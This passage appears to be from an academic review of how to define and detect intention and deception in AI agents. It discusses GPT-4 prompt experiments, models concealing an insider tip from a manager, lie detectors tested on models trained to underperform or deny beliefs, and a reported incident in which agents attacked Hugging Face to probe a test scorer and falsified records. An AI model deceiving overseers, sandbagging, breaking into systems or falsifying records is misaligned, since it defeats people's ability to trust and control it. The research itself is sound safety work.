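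The experiment shows how the test would work in practice, but it departs from the definition in two ways. Putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but does not guarantee that the agent gets it. Ward and colleagues also did not test every combination of outcomes, which they consider infeasible. They therefore claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end of the level. An agent pursuing both the coin and something else there would have behaved the same way.

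The conclusion about the first agent also assumes that the agent is competent. It may want to reach the end of the level and be good at getting there, or it may want the coin and have learned only one way of looking for it. Its movements fit both explanations, but in the second case the agent is far from robustly optimal, so the theorem would not apply.

### What responses to interventions leave open

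Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent responds well to enough interventions, an observer can reconstruct the true causal model of everything that influences its utility from the policies the agent would adopt under those interventions. This holds for almost all decision problems of a certain kind. Any agent that adapts this well must therefore have learned that model, at least implicitly.

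For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the corner shop is open, and the observer wants to know the probability p that the agent gives to "open". The observer forces the shop to open in a random fraction q of cases and tells the agent what q is. The probability of "open" is then q + (1 − q)p, and the agent switches its bet from "closed" to "open" when this passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 1/6, then p must be 0.4. In the full proof, the observer searches for such switching points over many mixtures of interventions. If the agent's policy is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

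Ward and colleagues cite this theorem in support of their behavioural test, since it implies that a robust agent's model roughly matches the real environment. But the theorem covers only problems in which the decision affects the agent's utility directly, not through anything else in the environment. Betting on whether the shop is open is one such problem, because the bet does not change whether it is open. Since intention requires a path from the decision, through the outcome, to the utility, an agent in such a problem can intend nothing beyond its own action and payoff. The war game and the shop game both fall outside the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to problems where the decision also affects utility through the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem supports the test for questions about intention only if that extension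 holds.

The observer must also know the agent's utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why the observer cannot infer it from behaviour alone. They consider machines that learn what people want by watching them, and they model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

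An obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- the agent wants nothing and acts from fixed habit
- the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds
- the agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always picks its worst option

Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation of behaviour also produces an explanation of about the same complexity. For example, a signaller could have the negatives of the original signaller's utilities, so that it wants to be attacked, and always choose the policy that is worst for it. It would behave exactly like the original after every possible intervention, so by the behavioural test it intends to prevent attacks. But under Definition 6 it intends nothing, because the honest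 policy is worth −2.8 to it and its actual policy only −2.9. The equivalence theorem excludes this case by assuming robust optimality, which no amount of watching could confirm.

Few people would take this backwards signaller seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think that we understand one another because we share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that we could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The first CoinRun agent is a more realistic worry, since it is normal for trained systems to be competent in one place and incompetent in another. An observer of an AI system can at least consult its training records, but for that agent the records would show a reward for getting the coin, which supports the less plausible of the two descriptions.

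The results differ in what they assume and in what they allow an observer to conclude:

| Result | What the observer has | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence theorem, Ward and colleagues | The agent's policy after every relevant guarantee | The agent is robustly optimal, gives up an alternative only for strict gain, and shares the observer's causal model | Behavioural and subjective intention coincide |
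| Recovery of a causal model, Richens and Everitt | The utility function, and optimal policies under all mixtures of simple interventions | The decision affects utility only directly, and the best policy depends on the environment | The true causal model of everything that influences utility |
| Ambiguity of goals, Armstrong and Mindermann | The full policy and environment | None about rationality; the argument from simplicity needs a reasonable programming language | Every goal fits the policy |
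| Limits of prediction, Bellot and colleagues | Decisions, results and utility in a familiar environment | The agent maximises expected utility and knows the effects of its decisions there | After a known intervention, the observer can rule out a decision only if the data satisfy a certain inequality |

### The observer's choice of variables

Even an observer who knows all of the agent's goals has to decide how to represent them. Suppose a signaller in the war game earns 1 for defending and 2 for not being attacked, whatever its type. It always defends and earns 3, because the target again attacks only if the signaller retreats. The honest policy earns 3 when the signaller is strong and 0 when it is weak, or 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average.

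| What the observer guarantees when the signaller is weak | Value of the honest policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 |
| No attack | 2.7 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| The payment for defending | 2.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| No attack and the payment for defending | 2.7 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |
| The signaller's total payoff | 2.7 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

The honest policy has to reach 3. If the model has a single utility variable for the total payoff, guaranteeing "no attack" is not enough to reach 3, but guaranteeing either the total payoff or the signaller's own action is. The target's decision therefore belongs to no smallest sufficient set, so the signaller does not intend it. If the model has a separate variable for each payment, guaranteeing both "no attack" and the payment for defending is enough, but guaranteeing only one of them is not. The two form a smallest sufficient set, so the signaller intentionally prevents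 an attack when it is weak.

The signaller, its policy and its payoffs are the same in both models. The signaller has two reasons to defend, either of which would be enough, as with Louis and his bomb. Guaranteeing both outcomes at once reveals both reasons only if the model has a separate variable for each. The choice of model also determines whether the signaller deceives the target, because the other two conditions for deception hold whenever the signaller is weak.

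Using separate variables gives the more sensible answer here, and an engineer who designs the reward could adopt the rule that every separate source of reward gets its own variable. An observer of a trained system cannot see whether the reward is one total or two payments, and would have to guess how the agent's reasons divide. The behavioural test has the same problem. If the observer prevents the attack and changes nothing else, the signaller keeps defending for the payment, and the observer finds no intention.

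### Agents without a model of the world

Definition 6 assumes that the agent has a causal model, but many reinforcement learning agents do not. A *model-free* agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. After training, it looks up an action without predicting its consequences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such an agent can still have intentions. They compare it to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, automatic human thought, though they warn that psychologists dispute whether thought divides into two systems. People act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time, so a lack of planning does not rule out intention.

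Ashton and Franklin test this idea on a legal definition from the philosopher Antony Duff (1990), under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward can stand in for wanting. Acting on a belief can be replaced by the effect of training, which makes actions more frequent if they led to reward. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the notion of belief too far, since the agent cannot represent what its action will lead to.

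Duff also proposed a test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. Some model-free agents store a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward from each state, and Ashton and Franklin suggest using it to look for something like disappointment. This could distinguish the two signallers that have the same policy. After defending while weak, the original signaller expects a reward of 2, which an attack would reduce to 0. The signaller rewarded only for defending expects 1 whether or not it is attacked. This comparison would be reliable only if the learner had experienced such attacks, and a target that never attacks a signaller that defends provides no such experience.

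Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them. This affects how to apply the behavioural test, because the definition of a policy oracle does not specify whether the agent may retrain after an intervention. If its policy is frozen, the first CoinRun agent ignores a moved coin, so it does not count as intending to get the coin. If the oracle includes the training process, moving the coins during training produces an agent that pursues them, so the same system counts as intending to get the coin.

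The test can miss an intention if it holds the policy frozen, though this seems the natural choice for labelling a deployed system's runs, since the frozen policy is what will act. For example, an AI shop assistant might have learned to say "closed" because this kept users at home, and now say it from habit. If it cannot detect that a user's door is locked, it will give the same answer even when she is guaranteed to stay in, and the test will find no intention. Retraining it with the door locked would remove the reward for lying and might change the answer, but an observer would then need the training process as well as the finished agent.

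## Applying the tests to language models

Researchers can easily change a language model's circumstances by editing its prompt. For example, to find out what an assistant would say if the user were certain to stay at home, they can add a sentence saying that she will. Since 2024, they have used edited prompts, models' internal scores and models' written reasoning to look for intention and deception. Most of these trials measure one part of a definition and assume the rest.

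### GPT-4 in edited conversations

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test for intention on GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, then added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome. If the meaning of its reply changed, they took this as evidence that it had intended that outcome.

In one prompt, a user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user to seek medical help. However, someone whose ambulance is coming needs different advice from someone who has called nobody, and a leaflet with an entry for each situation could contain both answers without intending anything.

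In another trial, the system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 called it a great choice and stopped hinting. If the question mentioned an apple, GPT-4 praised the apple and kept hinting at the banana. The apple version is a control, showing that GPT-4 did not stop hinting merely because the user had named a fruit.

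Ward and colleagues then added an instrumental step. They told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user said "monkey". By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words. The prompt supplied both the goal and the means, so this trial mainly shows that the test can detect an intention the experimenters gave the model.

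The test gave a stranger result for a translation. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", naming the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user the recipe, because it refused once the user was certain to know it.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle, in which case it did not intend to teach the user how to make it. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the recipe from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

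Neither explanation supports the literal reading, and neither does the fact that the new reply was a refusal. If GPT-4 had intended the user to learn the recipe, the user's existing knowledge would have made the translation pointless, but it would not have been a reason to refuse. The test checks only whether the reply changed, not how it changed. A control like the apple would help. The user could name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it, and if GPT-4 still refused, the name would be the likely cause.

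These trials measured intention by how GPT-4 responded to one guarantee at a time. They relied on the assumptions that GPT-4 had the same causal model as the researchers and adapted almost optimally to changes, because the theorem linking behavioural to subjective intention requires both. The paper prints only one reply to each prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some of the changes in its replies could be due to chance.

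### What an edited prompt changes

Adding a sentence to a prompt seldom intervenes on only one mechanism, because it also affects the model's beliefs about the user, its understanding of the task and often its goals.

Suppose the shop assistant says "closed", but changes its answer to "open" when the user adds, "I'm staying in today whatever you tell me." It may have told the truth because it no longer had a reason to lie, which is what the test is meant to detect. But it may also have changed its answer because it inferred from this odd remark that somebody was testing it, or that the user suspected it of lying.

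In the example of the secretly locked front door, the assistant could not respond to the guarantee because it did not know about it. Editing a prompt can create the opposite problem, because an edit that tells the model about the guarantee may also give it other information.

Controls can narrow down the explanations for an agent's behavior. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) compares the effect of editing the information that should decide an agent's action with the effects of editing irrelevant details and of using decisive information from a different case. This shows whether the agent's actions follow the information in the prompt. Jia makes no claim about psychological states.

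### Four ways to misread a false answer

Shkolnikov, whose coin-flip trader misreports its trades by chance, has also run controlled experiments on real models. His preprint, which he posted in September 2026 as its only author, names four mistakes that researchers can make when a model appears to deceive:

- *Deferred commitment:* they treat a model's later report of a choice or reason as proof that it had already made that choice or had that reason.
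- *Selection misattribution:* they treat a false answer as the model's preference when random sampling picked it.
- *Utility misattribution:* they treat a preference for a falsehood as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.
- *Emergence misattribution:* they credit the model with inventing a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training supplied.

Shkolnikov used the way language models produce text to separate a model's preference from chance. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a sampling rule then picks one, often at random but favouring high scores. Anyone can download the two models he tested, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and read these scores before sampling.

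His test for deferred commitment is a guessing game. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His program inserted that reply, so the text up to that point was identical in every run. Because a model's internal state depends only on the text so far, no run could contain a secret choice that another run lacked. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers across runs were spread over all ten.

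In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and when he asked for the number listed beside it, both models preferred the correct number in all 160 cases. Under repeated questioning, the models' answers drifted only when the prompt had not fixed a choice. Luo and colleagues (2026) had interpreted similar drift as a change in a model's beliefs, but these results suggest that the model may not have had a settled belief.

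The same problem affects any test that asks a model afterwards what it knew. If the shop assistant answers "closed" and later answers that it knew the shop was open, the second answer shows how it responds to the new question, which may not reflect what it believed earlier. It is better evidence of an earlier belief if the opening hours were in the prompt from the start, as option 8 was.

To study selection, Shkolnikov gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether a log with seven warnings had more than five. His sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false, even where the model had scored the true answer higher. When a random selector outside the model chose between the two answers, it picked the false one about 53% of the time.

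A sampled falsehood can still be the system's fault. In the causal models, an agent's policy can include randomness, so a shop assistant that ranks "open" first but says "closed" one time in five has a policy of misleading a fifth of its users on open days. The scores matter more for choosing a remedy, because a stricter sampling rule would fix this assistant but not one that ranks "closed" first.

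### The insider trader

Shkolnikov's other experiments rebuild a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on inside information and hid this from its boss. In his version, the model plays Alpha, a trading system that has received a confidential tip about a merger and bought shares. Its manager, Amy, asks whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. The tip is in the prompt, so answering "no" contradicts something the model has just read. Shkolnikov measured the model's preference for concealing the tip:

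- preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

He then changed the prompt and recorded how far this preference moved, in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not already know about the tip (compared with a version where she does) | +33 | +13 |
| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment keeps the gains | +12 | +9 |
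| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| Alpha has a motive to conceal, and the prompt also supplies the tactic | +48 | +24 |

The first row is the preprint's best evidence that a model's answer depends on whether it can mislead somebody. The answer did not affect the gains in either version of that comparison. However, the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but only 8 and 1 when "no" meant admitting it.

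Another weakness of the comparison is that the sentence saying Amy knows about the tip repeats the fact she goes on to ask about, so the models may have been more truthful because the answer was in the prompt twice. That sentence also makes deceiving Amy impossible, whereas the behavioural test for intention would guarantee that she stays ignorant and check whether the model then becomes honest. A follow-up experiment came closer to that test by including cases in which Amy has no record of the tip's source and won't read the report, but it did not establish that the models were responding to what Amy might come to believe.

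The second and third rows concern utility. A model that pursued Alpha's stated objective should conceal more when concealment keeps the gains and less when it forfeits them. The profit objective increased concealment in both cases, though by less when concealment forfeited the gains. The models may associate profit-seeking traders with secrecy rather than work out whether concealment would increase profit. But they also did poorly on questions testing their understanding of the payoff rules, so Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory. Without those questions, an observer could easily mistake a model's misunderstanding of the rules for an absence of intention.

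He also tried to separate the character's goal from the model's own task. He told the models that Alpha was fictional and that the experiment scored their own performance separately, then set Alpha's gains against that score. The score shifted Gemma's answers by about 6 points and Qwen's by 11, while Alpha's gains shifted them by 1 and 3. The two stakes were not comparable in size, so these figures can't establish which goal the models weighted more heavily. They still show why Definition 6 is difficult to apply. It requires a single account of what the agent values, but a model playing a character may respond to both the character's utility and its own.

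The experiment in the last row tests where a deceptive strategy comes from. The models concealed the tip much more when told to describe the trade as the result of public analysis than when given an objective and a reason to hide the tip. The gap remained when they reasoned before answering. It is not very surprising, because the experiment compares an instruction to conceal with a motive for concealing. Shkolnikov accepts that the models might still devise such strategies themselves. He did not preregister this experiment, unlike the guessing game, the equipment log and the main experiment on Amy's knowledge.

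The insider-trader experiments therefore measure preference and how it changes with the listener's knowledge and with stated goals. They assume belief because the tip is in the prompt, and they don't measure any effect on a real listener, since Amy is fictional.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Amy's absence is a problem beyond this experiment. To test a deception detector, researchers need cases they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have such cases for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something.

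It is often unclear whether a system has a strategy or only a habit. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

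A similar question arises about a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which misled the monitor. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have just acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries alone do not show which.

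Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the president's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well and described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like this, it often named AI safety researchers. An author who writes lines for a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and the same may be true of a model that plays Alpha. If Gemma and Qwen treated Amy as fictional, they could not have meant to change anyone's beliefs.

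A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it claimed to be Qwen. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini made an honest mistake, like the shop assistant with the wrong opening hours, and a researcher would be wrong to label the claim a lie just because Gemini identifies itself correctly in other conversations.

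Smith and colleagues trace these ambiguities to the relationship between beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of the three can often infer the third. Biologists can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can then work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's words are also its only actions, so an observer cannot compare what it says with what it does. They therefore suggest studying agents that use tools. If the shop assistant told one user that the shop was closed and then placed another user's order for immediate collection there, the order would be good evidence that it knew the shop was open.

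These case studies measure how plausible models find a prompt and how firmly the models hold to an assigned identity. Both are relevant to belief, but the studies do not establish whether the models intended to deceive anyone.

### Deception under ordinary prompts

One way to avoid role-play is to ask models plain questions and give them no reason to lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists invented people, facts about who can contact whom, and rules for combining those facts. The model has to say whether one person can reach another. In some puzzles a complete chain of contacts connects the two people, and in others a link is missing.

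Wu and colleagues calculate two scores. The Deceptive Intention Score compares accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle, and the Deceptive Behavior Score looks for contradictions between a model's answers to a long question and to a shorter one about the same facts:

- intention score = log [P(correct when the chain is complete) / P(correct when a link is missing)]
- behaviour score = P(wrong on the long question and right on the short one)

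If the two kinds of puzzle are equally hard, a model whose only goal is to answer correctly should do equally well on both and have an intention score of 0. The short question stands in for belief, because psychologists have found that people are more likely to reveal what they think when a question is easy. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in a reversed form and combine the results by a geometric mean. This cancels out any general bias toward "yes" or "no", because such a bias raises the ratio inside the intention score for one form and lowers it for the other.

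Wu and colleagues tested 16 models. For most of them, the two scores rose together as the puzzles became harder, and more capable models did not always score lower. They accept that neither score is enough alone, because a high intention score may reflect a systematic mistake and a high behaviour score may come from guessing at hard questions. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception that the model itself initiated.

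However, a careless model could score highly on both. Suppose it answers that a chain is complete unless it detects a gap, and that it detects only half the gaps in long lists. It gets every complete chain right, so its intention score is log (1 / 0.5) = 0.69. It detects every gap in short lists, so its behaviour score on puzzles with a missing link is 0.5. Reversing the questions would not help if the model made the same mistake in both forms. The model would miss more gaps in longer lists, so both scores would also rise with difficulty, as they did in the experiment.

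Shkolnikov similarly objects that the uneven errors may reflect limited ability, that nothing shows the model benefits from misleading the user, and that the answer to a later, easier question does not establish what the model believed earlier. Wu and colleagues measured uneven errors and contradictions, then interpreted them as intention and belief. They did not measure whether anybody was misled. Their method has two advantages over the role-play tests: every puzzle has a provably correct answer, and the prompt gives the model no character to play.

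### Models with verified beliefs

The study that goes furthest in checking belief, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. The model must also hold this belief in the conversation where it makes the statement, not just in another one.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. For most of these models, they found little evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to be concealing. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn to produce the words without any belief about the sky, and it is not lying in either case.

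Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen. Some act on a belief that the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, or invent citations. To make each model, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected responses generated with that prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained on the edited responses without the system prompt. They discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

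Training on that reasoning might have taught the models to write about a belief they did not have, so Cooney and colleagues also tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked the models to translate a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on the newer version of Qwen acted on the learned gender in 78% of such tasks, and those based on the older version did so in 60%. French normally uses masculine endings when the speaker's gender is unknown, so feminine endings are more convincing evidence. The models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

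Smith and colleagues had thought this kind of check promising because it tests for a belief's effects on tasks other than stating or denying it. It also addresses part of Shkolnikov's objection to later reports, since the model uses the belief without being asked about it.

Cooney and colleagues used these models to test lie detectors. The table below gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

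| Detector | Evidence it uses | Lies the prompt induced | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal activity as the model answers that follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last detector comes from Pacchiardi and colleagues, who defined lying in terms of incentives. All three detectors did well on lies induced by a prompt, and across 31 models they tended to do better on more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, two of the detectors performed close to chance. The Apollo probe still gave lies higher scores than honest answers about 75% of the time. Part of its failure therefore seems to come from the threshold for calling an answer a lie, which Cooney and colleagues had set using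 ordinary conversations.

A fourth detector, another language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer, reached 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief. They acknowledge a circularity, since establishing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only lies that leave some evidence. A model that lied without writing down its belief would not have passed the study's checks, and may be much harder to detect.

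Even a detector with an accuracy of 0.82 would produce unreliable labels if lies were rare. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 10,000 answers, and a detector catches 82% of lies and passes 82% of honest answers. It flags 82 lies and 1,782 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. The flags could still help an auditor decide which conversations to read. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful in this supporting role but cannot yet justify confident claims about what a model believes.

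Their study measured belief more carefully than the others did, and did not measure the intention to deceive or the effect on a listener. A label for *lied* could follow the same approach, but a label for *deceived* would also need those two measurements.

### A motive for the Hugging Face attack

Investigators sometimes have to attribute a motive to AI agents after the agents have caused harm. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder, a news site, relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found instead that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked.

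Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. These showed that the agents had already found a way to produce the required answers. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented this check.

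METR's evidence resembles the behavioural test for intention. The agents attacked even though they already had the answers, as though somebody had guaranteed them, so getting the answers was probably not a sufficient reason for the attack. The explanation also depends on the agents' subjective model, since it is hard to explain why agents with the right answers would attack using only facts about how the real scorer worked.

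The evidence is limited, partly because the transcripts were so long and numerous that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which it describes as often unreliable. Its data also lacked some of the communication. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under study had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. A controlled experiment could place similar agents in a sealed simulation, show them how the scorer worked, and check whether they still attacked.

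Shkolnikov argues that the incident is strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the task prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the agents working. This is compatible with METR's account, which concerns what the agents were trying to achieve, not where the objective came from. The disputes over the agents' goal and its source may not matter much for a label such as "intended the break-in". Direct intent covers means as well as ends, and breaking in was the agents' means of getting what they wanted, whether that was answers or information about the scorer.

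## Computing the labels by machine

An observer has to guess at a language model's beliefs and goals, but the designer of a small simulated game can write down everything its agents believe and want. A program can then apply the definitions exactly. Sahbane and colleagues wrote such a program for deception and used it to train agents in two games.

### What the labelling function needs as input

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates ordinary labels with a robot that moves around a grid of six squares, some labelled *hazard* or *goal*. An engineer attaches these labels once, and they stay the same whatever route the robot takes. A model checker can then calculate, for instance, the highest probability that any policy has of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard. For simple questions like this, its running time grows linearly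 with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states.

The labels *intended* and *deceived* need much more:

| Label | What the labelling function takes as input |
|---|---|
| *hazard* | The current state |
| *intended the outcome* (Definition 6) | The setting, the agent's causal model and utilities, its policy, the reference policies, and the outcome |
| *intended the outcome* (behavioural test) | The setting, a causal model without utilities, a policy oracle, and the outcome |
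| *deceived the target* | Everything that Definition 6 needs, with the target's decision as the outcome, plus the target's policy, a proposition, and how both agents would act if they could observe whether it is true |

A trace supplies at most the setting, and often only part of it. But if an engineer fixes all the other inputs, a program can compute the verdict for each setting in advance and store them in a table. In the war game, the table has one row for a weak signaller, which deceives the target, and one for a strong signaller, which does not. If the state records the signaller's type, a model checker can look up *deceived* as easily as *hazard*. Most of the computation goes into producing the table, and a new policy requires a new table.

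### The deception check, line by line

The program takes a structural causal game, the policies of a signaller and a target, a reference policy for the signaller, and one proposition φ. It returns "true" if the signaller deceives the target about φ in any setting. Its nine lines do the following:

1. Take the next setting.
2. Run the game in that setting with the given policies.
3. Work out whether the signaller intends to cause the target's decision, compared with the reference policy.
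4. Work out whether the signaller believes φ and whether the target does.
5. Check whether φ is true.
6. Mark the setting as deceptive if the signaller intends the target's decision, the target believes φ, the signaller does not believe φ, and φ is false.
7. If the setting is deceptive, return "true" and stop.
8. Otherwise, go back for another setting.
9. If no setting was deceptive, return "false".

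In the war game, φ is "the signaller is strong", the policy is to always defend, and the reference policy is the honest one. When the signaller is strong, φ is true, so line 6 does not mark the setting. When the signaller is weak, all four conditions in line 6 hold, so the program returns "true".

That answer applies to the whole policy. A labelling function must return an answer for each run, so an engineer would remove the early stop in line 7 and keep the result of line 6 for every setting. The program could also compute most of line 3 once, before the loop, because that line compares averages over all the settings.

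### Training with a shield

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Sahbane and colleagues apply the idea to whole policies during training. Training starts with a policy known to be safe, which is also the initial reference. In each round, the program calculates the signaller's best policy and runs the deception check on it. If the check detects no deception, the signaller adopts that policy, which becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the signaller keeps its old policy.

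They compare this shield with *path-specific objectives*, a method in which the designer removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's, draws the target's decision from a fixed distribution, and trains the signaller in this modified game. In the war game, the signaller then cannot prevent an attack and can gain only by choosing the action that suits its type. An honest policy earns 1 on average and always defending earns 0.9, so the signaller learns to be honest. The method needs no proposition, reference policy or test of belief, but it also prevents the signaller from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate with the target.

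The second game shows the drawback of this. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a switch Y is on one time in ten. The signaller sees both and reports a number to the target, which sees only the report and bets on the value of X. The signaller earns something if the bet is right, but when Y is on, it earns more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The signaller can always report X, or report the next number when Y is on and X otherwise. In either case, the target does best to bet on the reported number, because even the dishonest signaller reports X correctly nine times out of ten.

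Suppose a correct bet earns the signaller 1 and the profitable wrong bet earns it 2. Honesty then earns 1, and the dishonest policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the wrong bet were guaranteed in all three settings where Y is on, honesty would also earn 1.1, so the signaller intends those bets and deceives the target in a tenth of the games. With path-specific objectives, the report no longer affects the bet. The signaller cannot earn anything, so every policy is equally good and it learns nothing.

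| Method | War game: deceptive? | War game: performance | Number game: deceptive? | Number game: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | No | Best honest policy | No | Best honest policy |
| Path-specific objectives | No | Best honest policy | No | Worse than the best honest policy |
| Neither | Yes | Best policy | Yes | Best policy |

The methods differ only in the number game, so this is weak evidence for the general claim that shielding tends to earn more. The shield's success may also depend on where training starts. If the program always proposes the policy that earns most, it will propose "always defend" in every round of the war game, and the check will reject it each time. The signaller then keeps its starting policy, which is good only if that policy was the honest one. Sahbane and colleagues also say that training replaces the reference as soon as it finds a better safe policy,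 so the program presumably proposes the policy that looks best from the games played so far. They acknowledge that they do not know whether the shield converges to good policies in general.

### Why the check is sound and complete

A check is sound if every "true" it returns is correct, and complete if it never misses a case. Sahbane and colleagues say their check is both because it tests every setting. But "correct" here means correct by the formal definition, so the check would also reproduce that definition's doubtful verdicts, such as the one on the assistant that truthfully mentions a delivery discount. The claim also depends on the inputs, since the check considers one proposition and one reference policy and needs the exact probabilities and utilities.

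It also assumes that the target's policy is fixed. That assumption is reasonable in the war game, where a signaller that defends is strong nine times out of ten. If six signallers in ten were weak, a target that could adapt would attack a signaller that always defends. A check that kept the target's old policy would then report a deception that no longer works.

Finally, the check is only as good as line 3. When Sahbane and colleagues explain the war game, they guarantee only the target's decision, which is enough when the reference is the honest policy. But suppose training starts from "always retreat". This policy is safe because the target attacks a signaller that retreats, so the target never counts as believing that the signaller is strong. The policy earns the signaller 0.1 on average. With "no attack" guaranteed, it would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is still less than the 2.9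 from always defending, because a strong signaller also gets a payoff for defending.

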